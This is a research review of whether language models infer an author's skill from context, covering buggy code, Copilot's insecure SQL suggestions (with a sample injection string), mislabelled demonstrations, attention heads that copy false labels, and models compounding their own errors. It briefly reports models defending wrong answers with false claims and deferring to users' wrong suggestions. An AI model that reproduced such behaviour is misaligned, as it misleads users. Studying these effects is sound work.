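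Borg and colleagues asked models to tidy up 5,000 Python programs without changing what the programs do. All the programs worked to begin with, but half scored badly on CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is for people to understand. The five open models, with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters, broke the low-scoring programs more often than the others, by 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on 1,000 of the programs, showed no significant difference. After its changes, 84.0% of the low-scoring programs and 86.8% of the others still worked. Claude Code, an agent built on the same model, kept about 95% of both kinds working, largely because it made cautious changes such as renaming variables.

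The extra breakages may mean that tangled code is harder to change safely. Poor code didn't prevent Sonnet from writing better code when asked to. It raised the CodeHealth scores of 82% of the badly structured programs that still worked. Two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, so they have an interest in showing that code quality matters.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, used larger projects and a newer model. They made clean and messy versions of six projects, with both versions of each project behaving identically. They had agents make code messy by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging helper functions into longer ones, while checking that the tests still passed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. Its success rate was the same on clean and messy code,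 but on clean code it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

Trivedi and Schmitt found that clean code had no effect on success, although a benefit would have better suited their employer, SonarSource, which makes the tool they used to measure cleanliness. But they measured whether the new code worked, not how clean it was, so the agent could have matched the messy style around it without affecting their results. Their messy code also worked as intended, so it contained few signs of incompetence like those in the Codex prompts.

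Faulty code seems to make coding agents less successful. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of real Python projects. They ran the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Each task began in a fresh session, so the agent's only record of the earlier work was the code. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

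Agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 7.6 points when the inherited code already failed earlier tests. When it passed them, the gap was only 1.4 points and could easily be chance. Working code by an agent was therefore about as good a starting point as the developers' code, and the drop came from faulty code. The agents weren't asked to repair the code they inherited, and they seldom did. Only 1.9% of the tasks that began with failing tests ended with every test passing.

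In one project in SWE-Maintain, the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, an agent had written faulty logic for splitting its input into lines. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic. This case resembles the unfinished functions of Dinh and colleagues more than the Codex prompts, because the agent has to build on the faulty code. Of the benchmark's 200 later tasks, 145 extend, modify or depend on earlier changes. The other 55 would better test whether the agent infers the author's competence. If it wrote worse code because the project looked like the work of a careless programmer, it should also solve fewer of the tasks that are unrelated to the faulty code.

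## Copilot, author names and insecure neighbouring code

The buggy examples in the Codex experiment were only indirect evidence about the programmer. A source file can also name its author directly, and a model trained on that person's code might write differently because of the name. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types and that then ran on a descendant of Codex. They also misspelled words, reworded comments and added safe or unsafe functions nearby, so the effect of the names can be compared with the effects of these other changes.

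### One database task and seventeen prompts

Many programs control a database by sending it commands in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a user's input straight into a command, an attacker can enter text that the database will treat as part of the command. This attack is called SQL injection.

Copilot had to finish a function for a web page that unsubscribes people from mailings:

```
def remove_email_from_all_subscriptions_ret_count(email):
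    db = get_db_connection()
```

A comment above the function asks for code that deletes the address from every subscription and returns the number deleted. An unsafe completion joins the address to the command, and a safe one passes it separately:

```
# unsafe
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
# safe
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
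```

With the unsafe line, anyone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as their address deletes every subscription in the table.

The researchers requested 25 suggestions for each version of the prompt and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked the rest for SQL injection vulnerabilities with CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, but did not check whether the suggestions performed the task described in the comment. The last column of the table covers Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, which programmers see by default.

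| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions | Share | Top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 | 24% | Safe |
| Author line names Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 | 16% | Safe |
| Author line names Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% | Safe |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% | Safe |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% | Safe |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 | 40% | Vulnerable |
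| "Remove" changed to "delete" | 9 of 25 | 36% | Vulnerable |
| "In a secure manner" added | 10 of 25 | 40% | Safe |
| Note added: "fixed" | 9 of 25 | 36% | Vulnerable |
| Note added: SQL injection fixed | 12 of 25 | 48% | Safe |
| Comment deleted | 13 of 25 | 52% | Safe |
| Comment moved inside the function | 6 of 25 | 24% | Safe |
| Login details read from environment variables | 8 of 25 | 32% | Safe |
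| Database library changed to postgres | 6 of 24 | 25% | Safe |
| Database library changed to sqlite3 | 9 of 25 | 36% | Safe |
| Safe database function added | 0 of 18 | 0% | Safe |
| Unsafe database function added | 17 of 18 | 94% | Vulnerable |

### Petrov and Pearce

Andrey Petrov is the lead author of urllib3, the most popular third-party Python library. Pearce and colleagues reasoned that other people had probably checked such widely used code for security errors, so his name should make Copilot more likely to follow good practice. The other name was that of Hammond Pearce, the paper's lead author. The results for the two names differ at roughly p = 0.02 on a simple two-proportion test, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance alone about one time in fifty.

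However, the results for neither name differ clearly from the control, as the same test gives about p = 0.5 for Petrov and p = 0.1 for Pearce. It is also unclear why Pearce's name should nearly double the share of vulnerable code. If Copilot had seen little of his work, his name would be weak evidence about skill, and author inference should give a result close to the control.

Edits that carry no information about skill changed the results about as much. Rewording the comment gave 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, and so did asking for code "in a secure manner". Across the fifteen prompts other than the two with an added function, 36% of suggestions were vulnerable. Their rates differ about as much as chance would produce if every prompt had the same underlying rate (p ≈ 0.2, chi-squared test). The control's rate was near the bottom of this range, which may be why so many of the edits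 seem to have made Copilot worse.

These tests are rough because they treat the suggestions as independent, although Copilot produced each batch from a single prompt. Removing duplicates also makes a rare suggestion count as much as a common one. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. The control prompt was a shortened version of one from another part of their study, and 8 of the 12 suggestions for that longer prompt were vulnerable. Shortening the prompt therefore changed the share of vulnerable suggestions more than either author name did.

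The top suggestion was safe with both names, so the names also made no difference to a programmer who accepted it. But changing "remove" to "delete" made the top suggestion vulnerable.

### Misspellings and reassuring comments

Misspelling is more likely to have had an effect. It produced the highest share of vulnerable code apart from the unsafe function, and it differs from the control at about p = 0.02. A careless speller may well be a careless programmer, so author inference predicts this result. But with sixteen edits to compare with the control, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. Deleting the comment gave a similar share, 52%, so Copilot may instead have done worse because it lacked a readable description of the task. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent, which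 could be due to either author inference or the poorer task description.

The researchers expected a note reading "fixed" to make Copilot's suggestions safer, because they assumed that such notes mark repaired functions in open-source projects. Instead, the share of vulnerable suggestions was higher than in the control, and higher still when the note mentioned SQL injection. Both shares are within the range seen with the harmless edits. They still show how hard it is to decide in advance what counts as a sign of competence, because a note about a repaired vulnerability may come from a careful maintainer or from a project that often has vulnerabilities.

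### A second database function

The effect of the neighbouring functions was far too large to be due to chance. Copilot wrote vulnerable code in 17 of 18 suggestions when the database function above the task was unsafe, and in none of 18 when it was safe. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the strongest predictor of vulnerable SQL is other vulnerable SQL in the same project, so a model trained to predict code would learn to rely on it.

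Their explanation leaves open why the association exists and how the model uses it. One programmer may have written both functions with the same habits, which would fit author inference. Copilot could also have copied the pattern, since the added function already contains a database command, the new function needs one, and the model only has to change the details. Copying is a much more plausible explanation here than in the Codex experiment, where the mistakes in the examples were unrelated to the next problem.

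In another task in the study, Copilot had to complete code that checked whether a web application's user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 suggestions contained hard-coded passwords or other credentials. When the prompt included code that loaded database credentials from environment variables, only 1 of 22 did. The researchers suggest that good practice tends to appear alongside other good practice. But the added code also gave Copilot the credentials it needed, so it no longer had to make any up. In the SQL task, environment variables could help only as a sign of a careful programmer, and they did not help.

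Password storage shows a similar pattern. Copilot protected passwords badly in 18 of 20 suggestions for a basic registration page, and in 17 of 20 when the prompt included code for generating a secure salt, the random text added to a password before hashing. Nearby security code helped more when it supplied what the task required. When the prompt imported bcrypt, a library for hashing passwords, instead of including the salt code, Copilot protected passwords badly in 5 of 21 suggestions.

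### The 2023 replication

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the earlier study's broad survey of weaknesses with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The paper did not repeat the experiment that varied the prompt for a single task, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the findings on author names, misspellings and neighbouring functions.

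Repeating the author-name test on the newer Copilot might not have revealed much. On the longer prompt from which the control came, vulnerable suggestions fell from 8 of 12 with the older version to 0 of 16 with the newer one, so a famous author's name could not have lowered the rate further. GitHub had also added a filter for common flaws, including SQL injection, so Copilot's visible suggestions no longer directly showed what its model predicted. The filter did not catch everything, and on another SQL task vulnerable suggestions rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27.

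### Junior and senior developers

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave 1,055 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Some prompts described the developer the model was assisting as either a junior with one year of experience or a senior with seven, and also stated the developer's nationality and gender. Others gave no background.

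Stated experience made little difference to correctness. Averaged over nationality and gender, Gemini solved 65.4% of the problems for juniors and 66.5% for seniors, compared with 67.6% when the prompt gave no background. GPT-OSS solved 40.9% for juniors and 41.5% for seniors. It solved 36.7% when the prompt gave no background, but more of its answers to those prompts were cut off, which may explain the gap. The researchers found no systematic effect on security, although these algorithm puzzles offered few chances to write insecure code.

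Gemini's code for juniors scored lower on an automatic measure of maintainability, averaging 68, compared with 73 for seniors and 76 with no stated background. GPT-OSS showed no such difference. If Gemini had been imitating the developer's skill, its code for seniors should have scored at least as high as its code with no stated background. Some of the drop may come from the measure itself, because Gemini often added greetings and text in the developer's language, which can affect the line counts used in the score.

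The developer in these prompts is also the reader rather than the writer. The results suggest that Gemini adapts to the person it is helping, but they do not show whether it would continue a junior developer's file as a junior developer would.

### Insecure code and current agents

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence about neighbouring code. The researchers asked agents to build web applications in folders that already contained up to five others, which the new application did not depend on. They made secure and insecure versions of each existing application, both fully working, and ran 96 tasks with GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

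Insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty folder, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4. The resulting 7.8-point gap is far smaller than Copilot's. The effect was much larger when agents had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, which required them to read the surrounding code. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included a safety check or lacked it. When that code lacked the check, the share of secure completions was 35.4 points lower on average across five agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

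Sun and colleagues also ran a comparison missing from the Copilot study. They gave the agents neighbouring code with kinds of security flaws that could not occur in the new application. If the agents had inferred from this code that the programmer was generally careless, they should still have written less secure code. The changes in security were small and inconsistent, even though the researchers had told the agents to follow the existing style. When the neighbouring code had only one kind of flaw, the agents' new flaws were mostly of that kind.

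This counts against broad inference about competence, at least in agents with post-training. It doesn't rule out a small effect, since each agent wrote only 288 applications per condition and even relevant flaws made a modest difference. A model might also infer something narrower, for example that the programmer is careless about passwords but careful about file paths. But the narrower the trait, the harder it is to tell whether the model is inferring something about the programmer or copying a local pattern.

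A single vulnerable example may not be enough to produce the effect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI and code security with experiments of its own, showed six models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 real functions. It reports no significant difference in how often the models reproduced vulnerabilities. But the raw counts lean towards copying. Across all six models, 287 vulnerabilities appeared only after the vulnerable version and about 187 only after the repaired one. The survey's test made a difference harder to detect because it treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, even though each function appeared in both.

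Insecure code can also reach a model from outside the file. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) tested tools that suggest a programmer's next edit. The test left unsafe SQL in the record of recent edits, while the code on screen used safe queries. Sun and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that insecure patterns can pass from the edit record into new suggestions.

### Asking for secure code

Adding "in a secure manner" to the prompt had no measurable effect on Copilot, and later results are mixed. In *Broken by Default* (2026), explicit security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable programs across five models only slightly, from 64.8% to 60.8%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a general reminder to follow good security practice helped all three agents substantially when they built a web application in an empty folder. In the C and C++ projects, the reminder narrowed but did not close the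 gap between completions where the similar code had its safety check and those where the check was missing. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's completions were secure every time when the check was present, but only 68% of the time when it was missing.

Compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring applications, but it also reduced the benefit from secure ones. The agents seem to have relied less on neighbouring code in general, without getting better at separating good code from bad.

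When Sun and colleagues had three agents review their own vulnerable completions, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. A model's explanation of its behaviour does not prove the cause, but these explanations agree with the controlled comparisons. In them, the agents describe following the project's conventions rather than imitating a weak programmer.

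## Worked examples with wrong answers

Code can be bad in many ways, so it is hard to tell what a model has picked up from it. Classification is simpler because researchers can make any number of the labels wrong without changing the rest of the prompt. A prompt might contain a dozen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. If a model estimates how competent the labeller is, wrong labels should make its own answers worse.

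### The dispute over random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong labels often did little harm. It tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

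Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5–16 points when models predicted the label directly, and replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by up to 16. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and how to lay out the answer. The model then classifies the new text using what it learned in training. If so, the model learns very little about the labeller or anything else from a wrong label.

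Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, came to the opposite conclusion using 17 of the same classification datasets. They fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of demonstrations with correct labels

The slope β₁ averaged about 0.31, so replacing all the correct labels with wrong ones lowered scores by about 31 points. On one hate-speech dataset, the gap reached 80 points for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

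Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Min and colleagues mostly reported averages over many datasets, using macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight. Yoo and colleagues used plain accuracy and examined each dataset separately. Their slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The slope was low mainly on tasks the model could barely do even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much.

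The way of obtaining an answer also matters. There are two common methods:

- Direct: choose the label with the highest P(label | demonstrations, review).
- Channel: choose the label with the highest P(review | demonstrations, label).

Yoo and colleagues found that wrong labels did less harm with the channel method. They suggest that the probability of a long text depends more on the model's training and less on the demonstrations. Min and colleagues used both methods. One of their models, MetaICL, was trained specifically to learn from demonstrations, and it lost less than one point with random labels.

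Random labels are also a mild test, because in a two-class task half of them are correct. At Yoo and colleagues' average slope, random labels would lower performance by about 15 points, compared with 31 if every label were wrong. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, even with the channel method. So the two sets of results are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

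The 80-point gap probably has another cause. One label is much more common than the other in the hate-speech dataset, so reversing every label also reverses which one is more common. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most attention heads copy label information almost at random, which biases predictions towards frequent labels. A model with this bias could get most answers wrong without learning anything about the labeller. But when Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label on such datasets, the average slope was still 0.19 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

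### Consistent swaps and random mistakes

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared different patterns of wrong labels across 14 classification datasets and 11 models, using up to 40 demonstrations. With 40 correctly labelled demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5%. Swapping the labels consistently, so that every favourable review was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", lowered it by 28 percentage points. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and a mix of half correct and half swapped labels lowered it by 12.

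The largest of these drops is the least informative about competence. Anyone who labels 40 reviews the wrong way round must be able to tell praise from criticism. A careless labeller who is wrong 40% of the time would make 40 mistakes in a row with probability 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in eight quadrillion. All 40 labels fit a new rule, in which "negative" means praise. A model that follows this rule has learned the task in the prompt, although the researchers score its answers as wrong.

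GPT-J's mistakes fit this reading. On datasets with more than two classes, its preference for the swapped label doubled over the 40 demonstrations, so it wasn't choosing wrong labels at random. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models on tasks that require understanding a given text and scored them against the swapped labels instead of the true ones. By that measure, all the models learned the new task from the demonstrations.

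Models are slow to adopt a swapped rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.4% with no demonstrations, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight with swapped labels, so it followed the new rule only about half the time. The paper concludes that small models can't reverse the meaning of a label, but its main evidence is a count that would be zero for any model, because no answer can match both the true label and the swapped one.

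Bigelow and colleagues also found that their model needed far more examples to swap sentiment labels than to take on a persona. This would make sense if the swapped rule starts out much less probable than the persona, since people seldom label praise as "negative".

Random and half-swapped labels bear more directly on competence, because no simple rule predicts them. A natural explanation is that the labeller doesn't know the answers or doesn't care. Author inference therefore predicts the drops of 0.15 and 0.12, but so do simpler explanations. Correct demonstrations can teach a model something about the task that random ones can't, so part of the drop may come from losing that information, as with Codex.

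A model that copied labels from similar examples would produce the same order of results. After a consistent swap, all the similar examples have the same wrong label. With random labels, similar examples have different labels, and when half the labels are swapped, about half of the similar examples have the right label.

### Reading GPT-J's answer midway

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the point inside the model where the wrong answers arise. A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The researchers applied this final conversion to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens:

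scores at layer ℓ = *W* × LayerNorm(*h*ℓ)

Here *h*ℓ is the running list after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and *W* is the model's conversion matrix. The result is the answer the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, and it reads the information in the form the model uses for its output.

In the early layers, GPT-J was about as accurate with false labels as with correct ones. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 of its 28 layers. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with swapped or random ones. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", because stopping at an earlier layer would have given more accurate answers.

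They also removed different parts of GPT-J after layer 16. Besides attention heads, each layer has an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately.

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, swapped labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing only the late attention heads helped as much as removing whole layers, so those heads, which can attend to the false labels, seem to make the answers worse. In many cases a better answer is available midway through the model, and later layers override it. GPT-J is capable of that better answer by Chen and colleagues' definition, because a direct change to its internals produces it. Similarly, the chess model Maia-2 represented threats that its predicted moves did not address.

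The midway answers were still 16 points worse after swapped labels than after correct ones at the same cut-off. False labels must therefore do some of their harm earlier, or keep the model from getting the full benefit of the demonstrations. Removing late layers helped some other models less. GPT-2 XL gained 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX gained 0.9, with standard errors of about 1.5 on each accuracy. Llama 2 7B, however, did better on every dataset when the researchers stopped it at layer 19.

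Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the letters "A" and "B" on a film-review dataset. After swapped demonstrations, GPT-J's midway answers were better than chance with the original words but not with the letters. GPT-J apparently starts with the usual meaning of a familiar label and departs from it later. This shows that it doesn't treat a swapped label as an arbitrary symbol, but not whether the later change comes from learning a new rule or from inferring that the labeller is unreliable.

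### The heads that copy false labels

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If the demonstrations label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the next word is "beet", some late heads take information mainly from the labels of the earlier vegetables and make "sport" more probable. They call these false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next last time.

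The researchers scored each attention head by how much attention it gave to the labels of examples in the same class as the new word, minus its average attention to the labels of other classes. They then disabled the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the model's heads. With swapped labels, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across the 14 datasets, and it lowered accuracy after correct demonstrations by only 1.3 points. Disabling five random heads made little difference. Because the researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, these results suggest that the same copying mechanism operates across quite different tasks.

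The results were less clear with the patterns more typical of incompetence. Disabling the five heads closed an average of 31.5% of the gap with random labels and 15.1% with half-swapped ones. These averages are unstable because some of the gaps were tiny. On one paraphrase dataset, the method closed 116% of the gap with random labels, and on several others the gap widened.

The heads select labels by the class of the example, whether or not the label is correct. To copy this way, the model must group beet with kale, but it doesn't have to estimate the labeller's skill. This is good evidence for a version of surface continuation, though removing the five heads left most of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they missed some relevant components, or that setting a head's output to zero disrupts the model in other ways.

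### When a wrong answer follows a rule

Similar heads can also support useful abilities. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums with answers that were always one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a new sum. Six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters learned to add the extra one, more reliably when given more examples. The expected answer to the new sum never appeared in the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

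Ye and colleagues traced this behaviour in Gemma 2 9B to three groups of attention heads. On their interpretation, the model first computes the ordinary sum. When it reaches the printed answer, one group of heads registers the difference between that answer and the ordinary sum. At the new sum, a second group retrieves this difference and applies it, and a third helps combine the results. Each head in the second group makes part of the change. For example, one raises the score of the ordinary answer plus one, while another lowers the score of the ordinary answer minus one.

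With 16 demonstrations, Gemma solved 86% of the off-by-one sums. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

The same six heads also help the model with a letter-shifting cipher and with addition in base 8, where 25+16=43 is correct but looks like a mistake if read as decimal. Ye and colleagues warn that disabling such heads to make a model more truthful could damage abilities like these.

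Their results also suggest that Gemma detects mistakes by comparing each printed answer with the one it predicted, and a model would need to detect mistakes to infer the author's competence. But these mistakes were perfectly regular, and the model used them to infer a rule. Sums that are wrong by a different amount each time would better test whether it also infers that the author is bad at arithmetic.

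### False steps in the reasoning

Demonstrations can include the steps that lead to an answer, and these steps can also be wrong. Min and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh in which wrong equations did less harm than expected, while reasoning taken from a different example did much more harm.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the effect of flawed demonstrations depends on how many there are. They tested open models on school maths problems, questions about dates, and a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up. Some demonstrations had correct steps but a false answer, and others had false steps but a correct answer. Four or five demonstrations of either kind made little difference, but 40 roughly halved accuracy on the maths and date questions.

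In the coin puzzle, where every answer is yes or no, false answers led the model to systematically reverse its own answers, but false steps had little effect. The false steps in the other tasks also followed a rule, because the researchers always swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, and moved dates by 30 days. A model could learn that rule just as it learns swapped labels.

The false answers to the maths and date questions were random, so they are better evidence about competence. The model had no rule to learn, yet its accuracy still fell by nearly half. It may have been imitating an unreliable writer who reasons well and then writes down the wrong number, or it may have learned from 40 examples that the final number doesn't depend on the steps before it. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether the steps the model writes also get worse, because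 only general carelessness should affect the steps.

### Wrong answers and current models

Demonstrations may have less influence on newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that correct worked examples no longer improved the reasoning of capable recent models and mainly showed them how to format an answer, though the examples still helped weaker models. However, *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, sometimes copy steps and even conclusions from an example that resembles the question, so even a correct example can cause mistakes.

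Recent experiments with stronger models have mostly used wrong answers to the question the model has to answer. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one correct solution to a competition maths problem and up to 12 incorrect ones. The model's accuracy fell as the number of incorrect solutions grew. The test used only two problems, both of which the model usually got wrong without help.

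*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a wrong answer presented either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on maths problems about shapes and by 40% on programming problems. Each model had already failed the programming problems once, so the 40% figure probably overstates the effect on ordinary work.

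These are large losses for capable, post-trained models, but a model can fail such a test just by repeating the wrong answer or deferring to the user. Nam and colleagues also found that models tended to reuse the approach of a correct solution when other approaches would have worked, which can't be due to a low estimate of anyone's competence. Using wrong answers to unrelated questions would prevent a model from simply repeating them, as the buggy examples did for Codex.

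## A model's own earlier mistakes

In most of the experiments on buggy code and false labels, someone other than the model wrote the mistakes. But a model also reads its own output as it writes, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. Self-conditioning is the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its own earlier ones are in the context. Author inference predicts this, since the model has to continue as the writer who made those mistakes.

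### False claims that support an earlier answer

An early form of the problem appeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested them on 1,500 yes/no questions, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. Both models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before any working, and were often wrong. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In new conversations, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

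Zhang and colleagues suggest that this "snowballing" happens because developers train models to write continuations consistent with the context. Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers, but when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning usually contained false claims of the same kind.

These claims are weak evidence that a model infers incompetence, because even an excellent mathematician who had said that a prime number is not prime could defend that answer only with a false factorisation.

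Mistakes also cluster in longer factual answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. However, neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so a single gap in the model's knowledge could produce both unsupported claims. Chakrabarti also compared claims only within answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones, which reduced this problem but did not remove it.

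### A running sum over 100 turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the model never has to defend an earlier answer. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the user names one word per turn, and the model adds the word's value to a running total and replies with only the new total. The researchers can rewrite any past reply, as in the last column of this example.

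| Turn | Word and value | Total in a correct history | Total after a rewritten reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 61 (rewritten) |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | −3 |

The paper counts a reply as accurate if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The correct reply after the false 61 is therefore −3.

Models could look up values or add two numbers almost perfectly when each task was given separately, and most got the first turn right nearly every time. Keeping the total was harder, and even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first test, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below one half until turn 69. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The cause could be the longer context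 or the growing number of mistakes in it.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of past errors. They replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every past reply is correct, a drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Histories with different error rates have the same number of turns, so any further drop must come from the errors.

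Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Length alone barely affected three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which were still nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But they too got worse as the researchers added errors.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3-8B partway through tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns of the same length. The failed actions lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral turns did. The difference was far larger in ordinary runs, where the model succeeded 40.1% of the time when it had made no failed actions and 6.7% of the time when failures filled at least 40% of the history. Much of that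 difference probably exists because hard tasks cause more failures.

### An error-prone persona or a confused total

Earlier research found that a model's personality can drift over a long conversation. Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to this drift and suggest that the model moves towards "a personality that makes errors". Their suggestion is very close to author inference, but their experiments don't test it against simpler explanations.

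Copying an earlier number explains little, because the next total usually differs from the previous ones. But a model could still extend a pattern, since another arbitrary number is a likely continuation when many earlier totals have nothing to do with the words. Similarly, an arbitrary number is likely after demonstrations that give random answers to maths questions.

Earlier mistakes could also make the current total ambiguous. When the history is correct, the model gets the same total whether it adds the new value to its last reply or sums all the values from the start. In the rewritten history above, the first method gives −3 and the second gives −7. A model that partly uses both may produce a number that matches neither, even if it hasn't estimated anyone's skill.

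If the model were imitating a careless writer, mistakes in one part of a task should spread to the others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) partly tests this. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 ledger records one at a time, with its own replies kept in the context. For each record it had to write a running count, put a code into capitals and add two integers. It also had to recognise repeated records.

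The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one past count by 10, and the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs. These results show how easily a false value persists, but that persistence can't explain the results on the running sum, where a correct continuation from a false total is scored as correct.

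Inserting irrelevant text before each record is a more informative test. The count then went wrong in all 20 runs and was false in 5,072 of 8,000 lines. In those runs, the error rate for the codes and additions was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without the inserted text. A model that took the false counts as a sign of a careless bookkeeper should have made more mistakes in the additions too. A modest effect is still possible, since results from a second machine are compatible with an increase of up to about 60%. Serval also cautions that the experiments don't identify the mechanism behind the model's behaviour.

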